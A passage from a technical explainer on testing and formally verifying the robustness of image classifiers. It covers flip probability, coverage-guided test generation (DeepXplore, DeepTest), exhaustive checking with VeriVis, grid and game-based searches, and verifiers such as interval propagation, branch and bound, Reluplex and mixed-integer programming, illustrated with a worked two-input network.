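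The flip probability is based on a metamorphic relation, so it needs no labels, but it can't detect a wrong answer that stays the same throughout a sequence. It also understates errors that begin partway through. If a network switches to a wrong class halfway through a 31-frame sequence and stays there, its flip probability is only 1/30, or 3.3%, although it misclassifies about half the frames.

Stability under these changes is also distinct from resistance to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training a network with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still reduced its mean flip probability by 41% on a version of the suite with smaller images.

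Some networks, such as CLIP and DINOv2, turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, so a test can't check whether the predicted class changes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) therefore measures how much the list changes when the image changes, partly with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists as vectors.

Nearby frames in a video are neighbouring inputs that don't have to be generated by a program. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked one frame from each of several thousand videos, plus up to ten frames before it and ten after, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs of frames and discarded those with a wrong label or a visible change in the scene. This left 3,139 sets with a median of 20 similar frames each. A network gets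 credit for a set only if it classifies every frame in it correctly.

| Training of the network | First dataset, chosen frame | First dataset, worst frame | Second dataset, chosen frame | Second dataset, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| The same, plus artificial corruptions | 68.8% | 53.2% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Adversarial training | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |
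| Photographs, then video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |

Across all 45 classifiers, the median drop in accuracy was 16 points on the first dataset and 10 on the second. These accuracies are also out of date, but the rows are still useful to compare. Training with artificial noise, blur or compression hardly changed the drop on the first dataset and increased it on the second. Good results on a synthetic suite may therefore not carry over to real video.

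The worst-frame score is exact for the recorded frames, since the network has run on all of them. It becomes stricter as the sets get larger, so a drop measured over 20 frames isn't comparable with one measured over five. Without the human review, the drop for one network would have been 1.8 points larger on the first dataset and 1.1 points larger on the second, partly because some frames no longer showed the same thing.

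### DeepXplore: comparing several networks

A fixed suite contains the same images for every network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, instead generate images on which networks trained for the same task disagree. Their program works as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled picture that all the networks assign to the same class, and pick one of the networks at random.
2. Compute the gradient of (the other networks' probabilities for that class) − λ₁ · (the picked network's probability) + λ₂ · (the output of a unit that no test has activated yet).
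3. Change the picture along this gradient, but only in a permitted way, such as brightening every pixel equally or covering part of the picture with a rectangle.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the networks disagree, then save the picture and move on to the next one.

The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control the weight of each term. With 2,000 starting pictures per run, the program found 1,969 to 1,996 disagreements for each of three ImageNet classifiers.

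When networks disagree about a picture that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The program misses errors that all the networks share. If a tester compares the two-input network with c = 1.99 to one with c = 2.5, the two disagree exactly where the first one fails. If the second network has c = 1.98 instead, both are wrong at (1, 0), and the program reports nothing there.

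### Neuron coverage by hand

The last term in step 2 is meant to raise neuron coverage, a measure that Pei and colleagues modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run. Code coverage is almost useless for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. In their experiments, ten random inputs ran 100% of the lines but activated no more than 34% of the units. They define

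neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test / all units

In the two-input example with a threshold of 0, the test (0.5, 0.5) gives hidden-unit outputs of 1 and 0, so coverage is 50%. Adding (0.5, −0.5), which gives 0 and 1, raises coverage to 100%. With c = 1.99, the margin is 0.99 on both tests, so the faulty network passes with full coverage. The single test (0.5, 0) would have given the same result, because it activates both units.

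*TensorFuzz* (2018) describes a finer measure, k-multisection coverage, which splits the range of values that each unit produced during training into k parts and counts how many parts the tests reach. In the example, each unit's output runs from 0 to 2. Even with 100 parts per unit, about 200 tests along the two diagonals, from (0, 0) to (0.994, 0.994) and from (0, 0) to (0.994, −0.994), reach every part without finding a failure.

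This happens because these measures treat each unit separately. At the counterexample (1, 0), both units output 1, and the failure depends on their sum. Between them, the first two tests had already made each unit output 1, but never both at once.

### DeepTest: generating road scenes

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied neuron coverage to three networks that steer a car from camera images. Their program applies two randomly chosen changes to a road picture, such as a rotation and a blur, each at a random strength. If the altered picture activates a unit that no earlier picture activated, the program keeps the picture, alters it further and gives priority to the same changes. After a set number of attempts that activate no new unit, it moves on to another picture.

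Guided search raises coverage efficiently. In one part of a steering network, 100 original pictures activated 46% of the units, 7,000 pictures with one change each activated 75%, and 254 pictures from the guided search activated 88%.

To decide whether a steering angle is wrong, Tian and colleagues use a relaxed metamorphic relation. The squared difference between the human driver's angle and the network's angle on the altered picture must not exceed λ times the network's average squared error on the originals. The number of reported errors depends heavily on this tolerance:

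| Altered pictures | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single changes, filtered | 23,391 | 330 | 3 |
| Rain | 6,133 | 741 | 63 |
| Fog | 9,018 | 4,448 | 2,801 |
| Guided search | 1,148 | 820 | 597 |

The filter removes changes, such as large rotations, that may alter the correct angle. At λ = 5 the total is 6,339 errors, of which Tian and colleagues judged 130 to be false alarms after looking at the pictures. One network under fog accounts for 4,112 of the errors, which probably reflect a single weakness.

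Fog and rain together produced 82% of the errors without any guidance from coverage. The guided search had a high error rate, with 820 errors from 1,339 pictures. But it applies several changes to the same picture, and this heavier alteration may explain the high rate just as well as coverage does. When a change has only a few possible settings, a tester can run every one, as the tool VeriVis does.

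### Does higher coverage find more failures?

The intuition behind coverage, as Huang and colleagues explain it, is that fewer undetected bugs should remain if tests have exercised more of a network's behaviour. Pei and colleagues' results already gave some reason to doubt this. In three runs on handwritten digits, switching on the coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements found from 2,394 to 2,114.

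Pei and colleagues reply that the number of errors is a poor measure, because small variations on one failure can inflate it. They argue that coverage makes the errors more diverse, and they measured diversity as the distance between each generated picture and its original. That is weak evidence here because the program could only brighten or darken these digits, so a greater distance mainly means a stronger change in brightness, not a different kind of failure.

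In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes a better test set. They added a term that rewards higher coverage to two well-known attacks and compared the resulting test sets. In most configurations, test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects and had images that looked less natural. The network's wrong answers were also more concentrated in certain classes.

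*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes of coverage-guided tools. It reports that adversarial examples are found throughout the finely divided space these criteria define, while natural images are sparse there. The tools would then find failures because they search for errors, not because they increase coverage. DeepXplore is consistent with this explanation, because its gradient pushes one network towards a different answer even with the coverage term turned off.

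Later proposals try to improve the measure. One, a layer-wise, distribution-aware criterion, considers the outputs of a whole layer together. In the two-input example, this could distinguish the pair (1, 1) at the counterexample from the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two tests, but it would still have to direct the tester to that pair among infinitely many others. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews the criterion and reports its own experiments. Neuron coverage can show that a set of tests has left parts of a network inactive, but high coverage is not evidence that few failures remain.

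### Test images from generative models

Adding fog to an image or rotating it doesn't change its content. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) argues that tests based on such changes therefore show little about how a network reacts when meaningful features change. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with separate controls for different features, to look for features that the classifier relies on but shouldn't.

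Other recent tools use diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise step by step. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adapts such a model to each test case, so a tester can control the result without collecting a special dataset. It reports more informative failures than earlier generative tools. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses diffusion models to vary the strength of an image change continuously instead of in five steps, and finds that the loss of accuracy depends on both the type of change and its strength.

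All these methods can produce pictures that no longer show the intended object. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that researchers commonly check by eye whether generated images are recognisable, or use automatic measures such as similarity to the original. It also reports that generators are most often judged by how many errors they reveal with a given amount of resources. Unless the images are also checked for validity, a generator can score higher by producing unrecognisable ones.

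A small share of invalid images can cause most of the reported failures. Suppose a generator is asked for 1,000 pictures of trucks, but 50 of its pictures don't show one. If the classifier is right on 97% of the valid pictures, it makes about 29 real errors. If it gives the 50 invalid pictures a label other than "truck", the tester counts about 79 failures, and nearly two thirds of them are false alarms.

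*CNS-Bench* uses a filter to remove pictures that no longer belong to their original class. In the pictures that remain, the generator may still have changed more than the tester asked for. *CNS-Bench* traces this to biases in CLIP's training data, and acknowledges that testers can't always attribute a failure to the intended change alone.

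## Checking every neighbour when the set is small

If a neighbourhood contains few enough distinct images, a tester can run the network on all of them, and if none fail, this proves that the network is robust on that neighbourhood. Suppose the inputs of the two-input example can only be multiples of 0.1. The square from −1 to 1 then contains 21 × 21 = 441 points. With c = 2.5, all 441 pass, so the network is robust there. With c = 1.99, the 21 points with x1 = 1 fail. The procedure is sound and complete, and the tester needs only the network's outputs.

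A norm ball around a photograph is far too large for this. Rotating, shifting or brightening a photograph produces far fewer images.

### How VeriVis lists the distinct images

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that runs a vision system on every distinct image that a given change, such as rotation, can produce. A rotation angle can be any real number, but a stored image has whole-number positions and pixel values, so many slightly different angles produce the same image. VeriVis looks for the critical parameter values, the settings at which the image changes.

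For brightness, only whole-number changes from −255 to 255 need checking. For contrast, at most 256 × 256 multipliers can give different results, because a multiplier only determines which of 256 values replaces each of the 256 old values. Only whole-pixel shifts need checking.

Rotation takes more work. A pixel at position (i, j), measured from the centre, moves along a circle, and VeriVis rounds its new position to the nearest pixel. The rounded position changes only when the circle crosses a line halfway between two columns or two rows. For columns, this happens when

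i·cos δ − j·sin δ = m + 1/2, for some whole number m

The condition for rows uses the other coordinate, i·sin δ + j·cos δ. Solving for the angle δ at every pixel and every m gives all the angles at which anything changes.

In a picture of 3 by 3 pixels, the corner pixels change position at 24.3° and 65.7°, and the pixels between them at 30° and 60°. These four critical angles divide the range from 0° to 90° into five intervals, and testing one angle from each interval covers every rotation in the range except the critical angles. Rounding could go either way at those four angles, so a careful tester would run the network on them too. The number of critical angles grows at most with the square of the number of pixels.

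### Failures and proofs on 15 vision systems

Pei and colleagues used VeriVis to test six ImageNet classifiers, four networks that steer a car and five commercial image-recognition services. They tested the classifiers on 12 kinds of change to the image, and the other systems on fewer. A classifier had to give the changed image the same class as the original, and a steering angle could differ by at most 0.1. They found failures in every system. The table shows the results for the classifier VGG-19, averaged over ten images per change.

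| Change | Range | Distinct settings (maximum) | Failures per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 42 | 5 |
| Shift | up to 10 pixels | 400 | 50 | 9 |
| Contrast | × 0.5 to × 2 | 32,512 | 3,496 | 225 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 25,308 | 715 |
| Scale | × 0.99 to × 1.01 | 244,036 | 2,456 | 1,799 |
| Shear (slanting) | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 61,593 | 1,864 |

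With only ten images, one bad image can dominate an average. VGG-19 averaged 61,593 failures under shear, compared with 711 for VGG-16, which has a very similar design.

The failing settings often followed no obvious pattern. In one brightness example, passes and failures alternated irregularly across the range, so testing only the two ends would not have been enough. Exhaustive checking found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a gradient search. That ratio overstates the advantage for a tester who needs only one counterexample per image, because it doesn't show how often the gradient search found none.

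The proofs cover much less than the searches. Pei and colleagues ran the classifier MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet test images and report the share that passed every setting of four changes:

| Change | Settings | Images with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 4 | 28.5% |
| Erosion (spreads dark areas) | 4 | 34.6% |
| Dilation (spreads bright areas) | 4 | 31.0% |
| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% |

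Each of these proofs required checking three or four altered copies. Two of the three reflections turn the picture upside down, so some failures are on pictures that a classifier for upright photographs may never need to handle. The proofs show only that the class stays the same, not that it is correct.

A rotation proof from VeriVis applies only to images rotated by rounding pixel positions, not to images rotated by interpolation or photographs taken with a tilted camera. Combining changes multiplies the number of settings to check, so rotation and shift together would need about 38 million runs per image. At VGG-19's 5.9 milliseconds per run, that would take more than two and a half days.

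Pei, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that VeriVis can't check a norm ball, even when each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit may change by only one step.

### Covering the gaps between grid points

A tester can also prove robustness on an infinite set from a finite number of runs, given a limit on how fast the margin can change. Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant, K. For any two points x and y in the neighbourhood,

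|margin(x) − margin(y)| ≤ K · distance(x, y)

Suppose the tester runs the network on a grid, and no point in the neighbourhood is farther than h from its nearest grid point g. The margin at any point x is then at least margin(g) − K·h. Since margin(g) is at least the smallest margin on the grid,

true smallest margin ≥ smallest grid margin − K·h

In the two-input example, changing both inputs by at most d changes the margin by at most 2d, so K = 2 when distance is the larger of the two input changes. A grid with spacing 0.4 uses the values −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 for each input, which makes 36 points. Every point in the square is within 0.2 of a grid point. With c = 2.5, the smallest grid margin is 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 everywhere in the square, and running the network on the 36 points is enough to prove it robust.

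On this network, one run at the centre would have given an even better bound, 2.5 − 2 × 1 = 0.5, but this requires the best possible constant, which is hard to find for a large network. A simpler method multiplies limits for the separate layers. Here each hidden unit can change by up to 2d, and adding the two units gives K = 4, which is larger than necessary because they can't both rise by 2d at once. With K = 4, the run at the centre gives a lower bound of −1.5, which proves nothing, whereas a grid of 10 by 10 points gives about 0.06.

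The rule also prevents a false proof. Suppose the tester divides the square into 25 equal cells and runs the network at the centre of each. With c = 1.99, all 25 points pass and the smallest margin is 0.39. Subtracting K·h = 0.4 gives −0.01, so the tester can't claim a proof, and the network does fail near the edge.

K has to be a proven upper bound on the slope. An estimate based on the steepest slope in a sample may be too low. For example, if every sampled point lies in the quarter of the square where both hidden units are inactive, the estimate is zero, because the slope is zero throughout that quarter.

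A small margin requires a grid with many points. With c = 2.01 the network is robust, but its smallest margin is 0.01, so even with K = 2 the tester needs 202 points per input, or 40,804 in total. The number of inputs affects the size of the grid far more. Testing six levels for each of 3,072 pixel values would take 6^3072 points, about 10^2390. The method is therefore practical only when a few parameters, such as an angle or a haze strength, describe the whole neighbourhood.

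### Searching in fixed steps through the layers

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) nevertheless tried to search discretised neighbourhoods of whole images. Their tool, DLV, described in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, raises or lowers selected values in fixed steps and checks whether the class changes. It can change pixels, or it can change the outputs of a hidden layer and then work backwards to an image that would produce them.

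Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the steps being minimal, meaning that no point within a step has a class different from the classes at both ends. If that holds and the steps cover the region, a complete search can't miss a counterexample. They acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical. DLV instead refines the steps from layer to layer, but only approximately, because exact refinement made the steps too small to search.

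Checking every neighbour can miss a change of class if the steps between neighbours are too large. One example is a network with two inputs that classifies points as above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), steps of 1 in each direction give nine points, all in the same class, although the curve passes through the square they span. A search with finer steps in the first hidden layer found the change of class.

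DLV also changes only some of a layer's outputs and divides them into groups that it treats as independent. This replaces one large search with several small ones, but DLV can miss failures that require a particular combination of changes across groups. For a street sign classified by VGG16, DLV reported the image safe against changes to up to 20,000 of the second layer's 3,211,264 outputs, or 0.6% of them.

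The tool's results were stronger when it was used as an attack. On 500 handwritten digits, it found counterexamples for 52.3% when it could change 75 hidden outputs, 79% with 150 and 98% with 450. These runs followed a single order of changes, so they don't prove that the remaining 2% have no counterexamples.

### The search as a game

In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) describe the search as a two-player game. A standard image-processing program first identifies visually prominent parts of the picture. One player picks one of these parts, and the other picks a pixel there and raises or lowers its value by a fixed step. They repeat this until the class changes or the picture leaves the neighbourhood. Monte Carlo tree search plays many partly random games and returns more often to the moves that led to nearby counterexamples.

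If the search explores every possible game, it finds the nearest counterexample on the grid. That could take about 10^60 positions for small pictures and 10^470 for ImageNet. To extend the result to points between the grid images, Wicker and colleagues require

step size ≤ 2ℓ / K

Here K limits how fast the network's confidence can change, and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs with different classes. They suggest estimating ℓ from training and test images or computing it with a verifier. The estimate is unsafe because, if inputs can take any real value, two inputs can be arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the boundary between classes. The true ℓ of a continuous network is therefore zero, and no grid step is small enough. Using the measured margin at each grid point, as in the two-input example, avoids this problem.

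The way Wicker and colleagues measure distance also leaves a gap. They add up the changes across all inputs and count a point as covered if the total distance to a grid image is at most half a step. With two inputs and a step of 0.4, the middle of a grid square differs from its nearest grid points by 0.2 in each input, or 0.4 in total, so it isn't covered. Measuring distance as the largest change in any single input closes the gap.

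Their experiments ended at a time limit or when the result stopped improving, so they provide counterexamples but no proofs. In a traffic-light classifier that had won a public competition, changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values altered the answer, and the search took 0.3 seconds per image. They also took 500 images that the network had not classified as green and made it classify all of them as green by changing an average of 3.23 values per image.

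Later work from the same line of research tries to find upper and lower bounds on the robust radius. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound, since the radius can't be larger than the distance to any counterexample. For lower bounds, it uses A* search, which explores the most promising short paths first, and alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the outcome of the game. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, uses a Lipschitz constant to guarantee that the bounds converge. If the search stops early, the bounds are still valid but may be far apart. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that discretisation works best with few inputs, and that the number of cases may grow too fast for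 larger networks.

### Grid search over rotations and shifts

Rotation and shift need only three parameters: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width. They tested every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 altered copies per image. They compared this grid with a gradient search of 200 steps and with the worst of ten random draws. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

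| Network | Unaltered images | Ten random draws | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.31% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on rotated and shifted images | 90.02% | 79.92% | 85.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, trained on rotated and shifted images | 65.96% | 50.62% | 66.05% | 32.90% |

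On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, gradient search left 62.69% of images correctly classified, although the grid contained failures for nearly all of them. Even ten random draws found failures for many more images than gradient search did. The reverse is usually true for pixel changes, where random draws are weak. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks and flat areas where a gradient search gets stuck. In the last row, accuracy is slightly higher under gradient search than on unaltered images, which can't happen with a working attack because the neighbourhood includes the unaltered image.

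Resistance to small pixel changes didn't protect against rotation and shift. A digit network trained on pixel-level counterexamples was only 1.20% accurate on the grid, compared with 26.02% for the ordinarily trained network.

The grid figures are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network often form several separate intervals, so an image can pass at two neighbouring grid angles and fail between them. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that accuracy was only slightly lower on a finer grid of 7,500 settings. That suggests the coarser grid had found most of the failures, but it doesn't prove that any particular image is robust.

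The gaps between grid positions are large in terms of pixel values. With shifts of up to three pixels on CIFAR-10, the positions are 1.5 pixels apart, so a shift can be 0.75 pixels from the nearest one. At a sharp black-and-white edge, interpolation turns this distance into a change of up to 0.75 in a pixel value, about 24 times the usual radius of 8/255.

For rotation alone, a tester could cover the angles between grid points by using a finer grid and a verifier. If the grid angles are about 0.116° apart, no pixel value in a rotated CIFAR-10 image can differ by more than 8/255 from its value at the nearest grid angle. About 520 angles cover the range from −30° to 30°. If a verifier proved local robustness at ε = 8/255 around the rotated image at each of these angles, the network would be robust to every rotation of the original image in that range.

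## How a verifier proves that no neighbour fails

A verifier can cover every image in a norm ball with one calculation, including those between grid points, because it computes with ranges of values instead of separate images. It starts from the range each pixel value may take, works out the range each unit in the network can then produce, and checks whether the margin can fall to zero. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and verifiers differ mainly in how they narrow them.

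### Interval propagation

The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and its radius r. If a layer has weights W and constants b, its weighted sums have

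midpoint Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of each range.

In the two-input example, both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then have midpoint 0 and radius 2, so each hidden unit outputs something between 0 and 2. With c = 2.5, this gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5

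This negative bound does not show whether any neighbour fails. The range of each hidden unit is exact, since one unit reaches 2 at (1, 1) and the other at (1, −1). But the bound is loose because the calculation allows both units to reach 2 at once, which would require x2 to be both 1 and −1.

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In a deep network, though, impossible combinations like this one accumulate from layer to layer, and the bounds for an ordinarily trained network are often useless. Gowal and colleagues penalised poor interval bounds during training, slowly increasing the radius from zero, which made the bounds tight. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, 8.05% of test images lacked a proof of robustness, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method.

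They also found the range of the margin directly, instead of subtracting the range of one class score from the range of another. A unit that adds equally to both scores cancels out of the margin, but subtracting separate ranges would count its variation twice.

### Replacing each unit with straight lines

Interval propagation loses track of which inputs make a unit's output rise. A verifier can keep this information by writing its bounds as linear functions of the inputs. ReLU isn't linear, but over a limited range it lies between two straight lines. If z is between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

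αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

Researchers call this replacement a linear relaxation. On the range from −2 to 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both hidden units lower the margin, so the verifier uses the upper line for each. With c = 2.5, this gives the same bound as in the earlier calculation of failure probabilities, margin ≥ 0.5 − x1. The x2 terms cancel, so this bound is better than the one from interval propagation. Its lowest value on the square is −0.5, at x1 = 1, so the verifier still can't prove that no neighbour fails. The upper line can overestimate a unit's output. At (1, 0), for example, both units output 1, but the line gives 1.5 for each.

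For a network with more layers, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
3. Repeat step 2 until only the pixel values remain.
4. Find the lowest value of this linear function in the neighbourhood.

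In step 4, the verifier can calculate the lowest value directly, without a search. In a maximum-change ball, it is the value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In a Euclidean ball, the verifier instead subtracts ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Step 2 needs l and u for every hidden unit, so the verifier must compute them first, either by the same procedure or by interval propagation.

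Other kinds of unit need their own lines. Many image classifiers use max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. In *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) use the input whose range has the highest midpoint as the lower bound. Their upper bound is usually a sloping line. For example, if one value lies between 0 and 2 and another between 0 and 1, the larger of the two is at most 1 plus half the first value.

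### Branch and bound

The straight lines introduce an error only for unstable units, whose weighted sums can be either positive or negative in the neighbourhood. A stable unit either always outputs zero or always passes its input on unchanged, so the verifier can treat it as linear. Both hidden units in the example are unstable on the square, but they are stable on a smaller ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0), where both sums stay between 0.1 and 0.9.

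A verifier can make an unstable unit stable by splitting the neighbourhood in two. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, describe the procedure, called branch and bound, as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. If it is positive, this part of the neighbourhood is finished.
2. Run the network at one point, such as the one where the lower bound is lowest. The result is an upper bound on the smallest margin, and if it is negative, the point is a counterexample.
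3. If neither step settles the matter, choose an unstable unit. Split the region into the part where the unit's sum is at most zero and the part where it is at least zero, and repeat the steps on each.

The proof is complete when every part has a positive lower bound. For c = 2.5, the lower bound on the whole square is −0.5 and the network's margin at (1, 0) is 0.5, so the verifier has to split. It splits first on the sign of x1 + x2:

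- Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5.
- Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x1 + x2, but the second still needs its upper line. The lower bound is −0.5, at (1, 1), so this part needs another split.

The second split is on the sign of x1 − x2:

- Where x1 − x2 ≤ 0, the second unit outputs 0. The margin is 2.5 − (x1 + x2), which is at least 0.5.
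- Where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, both units output their sums. The margin is 2.5 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.5.

Together the three finished cases cover the square, so every neighbour has a margin of at least 0.5.

With c = 1.99, the first lower bound is −1.01, reached on the edge x1 = 1. The verifier runs the network at a point on that edge, such as (1, 0), gets a margin of −0.01, and returns the point as a counterexample without having to split.

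A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the sign of a unit's sum. For c = 2.5, three strips are enough: x1 from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. In each strip, the units' sums have narrower ranges, and the straight lines give a positive bound. But if c is 2.01, the last strip has to be about 0.01 wide, while the three cases based on the units still complete the proof. With thousands of pixels, halving each input range even once would produce too many parts to check. De Palma and colleagues cite evidence that splitting on units works better for convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

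The choice of which unit to split also matters, because a poor choice can leave both halves as hard to prove as the whole. De Palma and colleagues estimate how much each possible split would raise the lower bound and choose accordingly.

### Reluplex and satisfiability

One can also state verification as a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any values of the variables meet a list of conditions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, make the conditions describe a failure. With z1 and z2 for the weighted sums and y1 and y2 for the units' outputs, the conditions for the two-input example are:

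- x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- y1 = ReLU(z1) and y2 = ReLU(z2)
- y1 + y2 ≥ c, so the margin is zero or negative

If some values satisfy all the conditions, the solver returns "SAT", and x1 and x2 are a counterexample. If none do, it returns "UNSAT", and the network is robust. These results are easy to misread because "UNSAT" is the good one.

Without the ReLU conditions, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear conditions, could solve the problem efficiently. Reluplex extends that method by letting a unit's z and y disagree for a while and then repairing the disagreement. With c = 1.99, a simplified run could look like this:

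1. All variables start at 0. Since y1 + y2 is too small, the program raises y1 to 1.99.
2. Now y1 doesn't match z1, so the program raises z1 to 1.99, which it can do by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.99.
3. This makes z2 equal to 0.01, so the program sets y2 to 0.01.

All the conditions now hold, and (1, 0.99) is a counterexample with a margin of −0.01. With c = 2.5, no series of repairs can succeed. Once the program has repaired the same unit five times, it splits on the sign of that unit's sum. This leads to the same three cases as before. y1 + y2 can't exceed 2 in any of them, so the program returns "UNSAT".

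Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Reluplex proved one property, which concerns a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others as active or inactive.

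The time needed also depends heavily on the radius. For one input, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness in 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks.

### Mixed-integer programs

In a mixed-integer program, all the conditions are linear but some variables may only take whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit a switch variable a, which is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

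y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The second and fourth conditions force y to equal z if a = 1, and the first and third force y to be 0 if a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then minimise the margin exactly. For the two-input example, the minimum margin is 0.5 when c = 2.5 and −0.01 when c = 1.99. The solver also returns an input for which the network has this minimum margin.

This encoding is closely related to the straight lines. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, then for l = −2 and u = 2 the last two conditions become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 2(1 − a). The largest y they allow is z/2 + 1, the same upper line as before. At (1, 0), this line corresponds to switches set to 0.75, but a real unit's switch must be 0 or 1. Solvers typically start from this relaxed problem and then split on a = 0 and a = 1, so they too use branch and bound.

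Tight values of l and u save time because they show that more units are stable, and a stable unit needs no switch. Tjeng and colleagues use fast interval propagation first, then compute tighter ranges with a slower method only for the units that still look unstable. On one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, the final solving step took an average of 0.08 seconds per image. When they calculated the ranges for all possible images instead of only the neighbours, that step took 56 seconds.

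*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports a definite result for every test image, for one digit classifier at ε = 0.1. It gives counterexamples for 4.38% of the images and proofs of robustness for the rest, so certified accuracy and robust accuracy under attack are both 95.62% for that network and radius.

### Better lines and cutting planes

The contest winner α,β-CROWN is named after CROWN, a method that bounds each unit with one lower and one upper line and works backwards through the layers. The α stands for the slope of the lower line. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. For example, when z is between −2 and 2, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −1 for ReLU(z) − z/2, while a slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum, 0. The α variant adjusts the slopes of all the units by gradient steps to raise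 the final bound. The program can stop after any step and still have a correct bound.

Better slopes can't help with the two-input example, because its bound uses only upper lines. Any method that relaxes each unit separately over the range from −2 to 2 can reach −0.5 at best. Li and colleagues call this limit the convex barrier. They report that even the tightest method of this kind usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete verifier. The network with c = 1.99 is at the lower end of that range. It is robust for every radius below 0.995, but separate lines prove this only up to 0.663, and interval propagation only up to about 0.498.

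A verifier can get past the barrier by considering several units together. In the example, every point in the square satisfies

y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1

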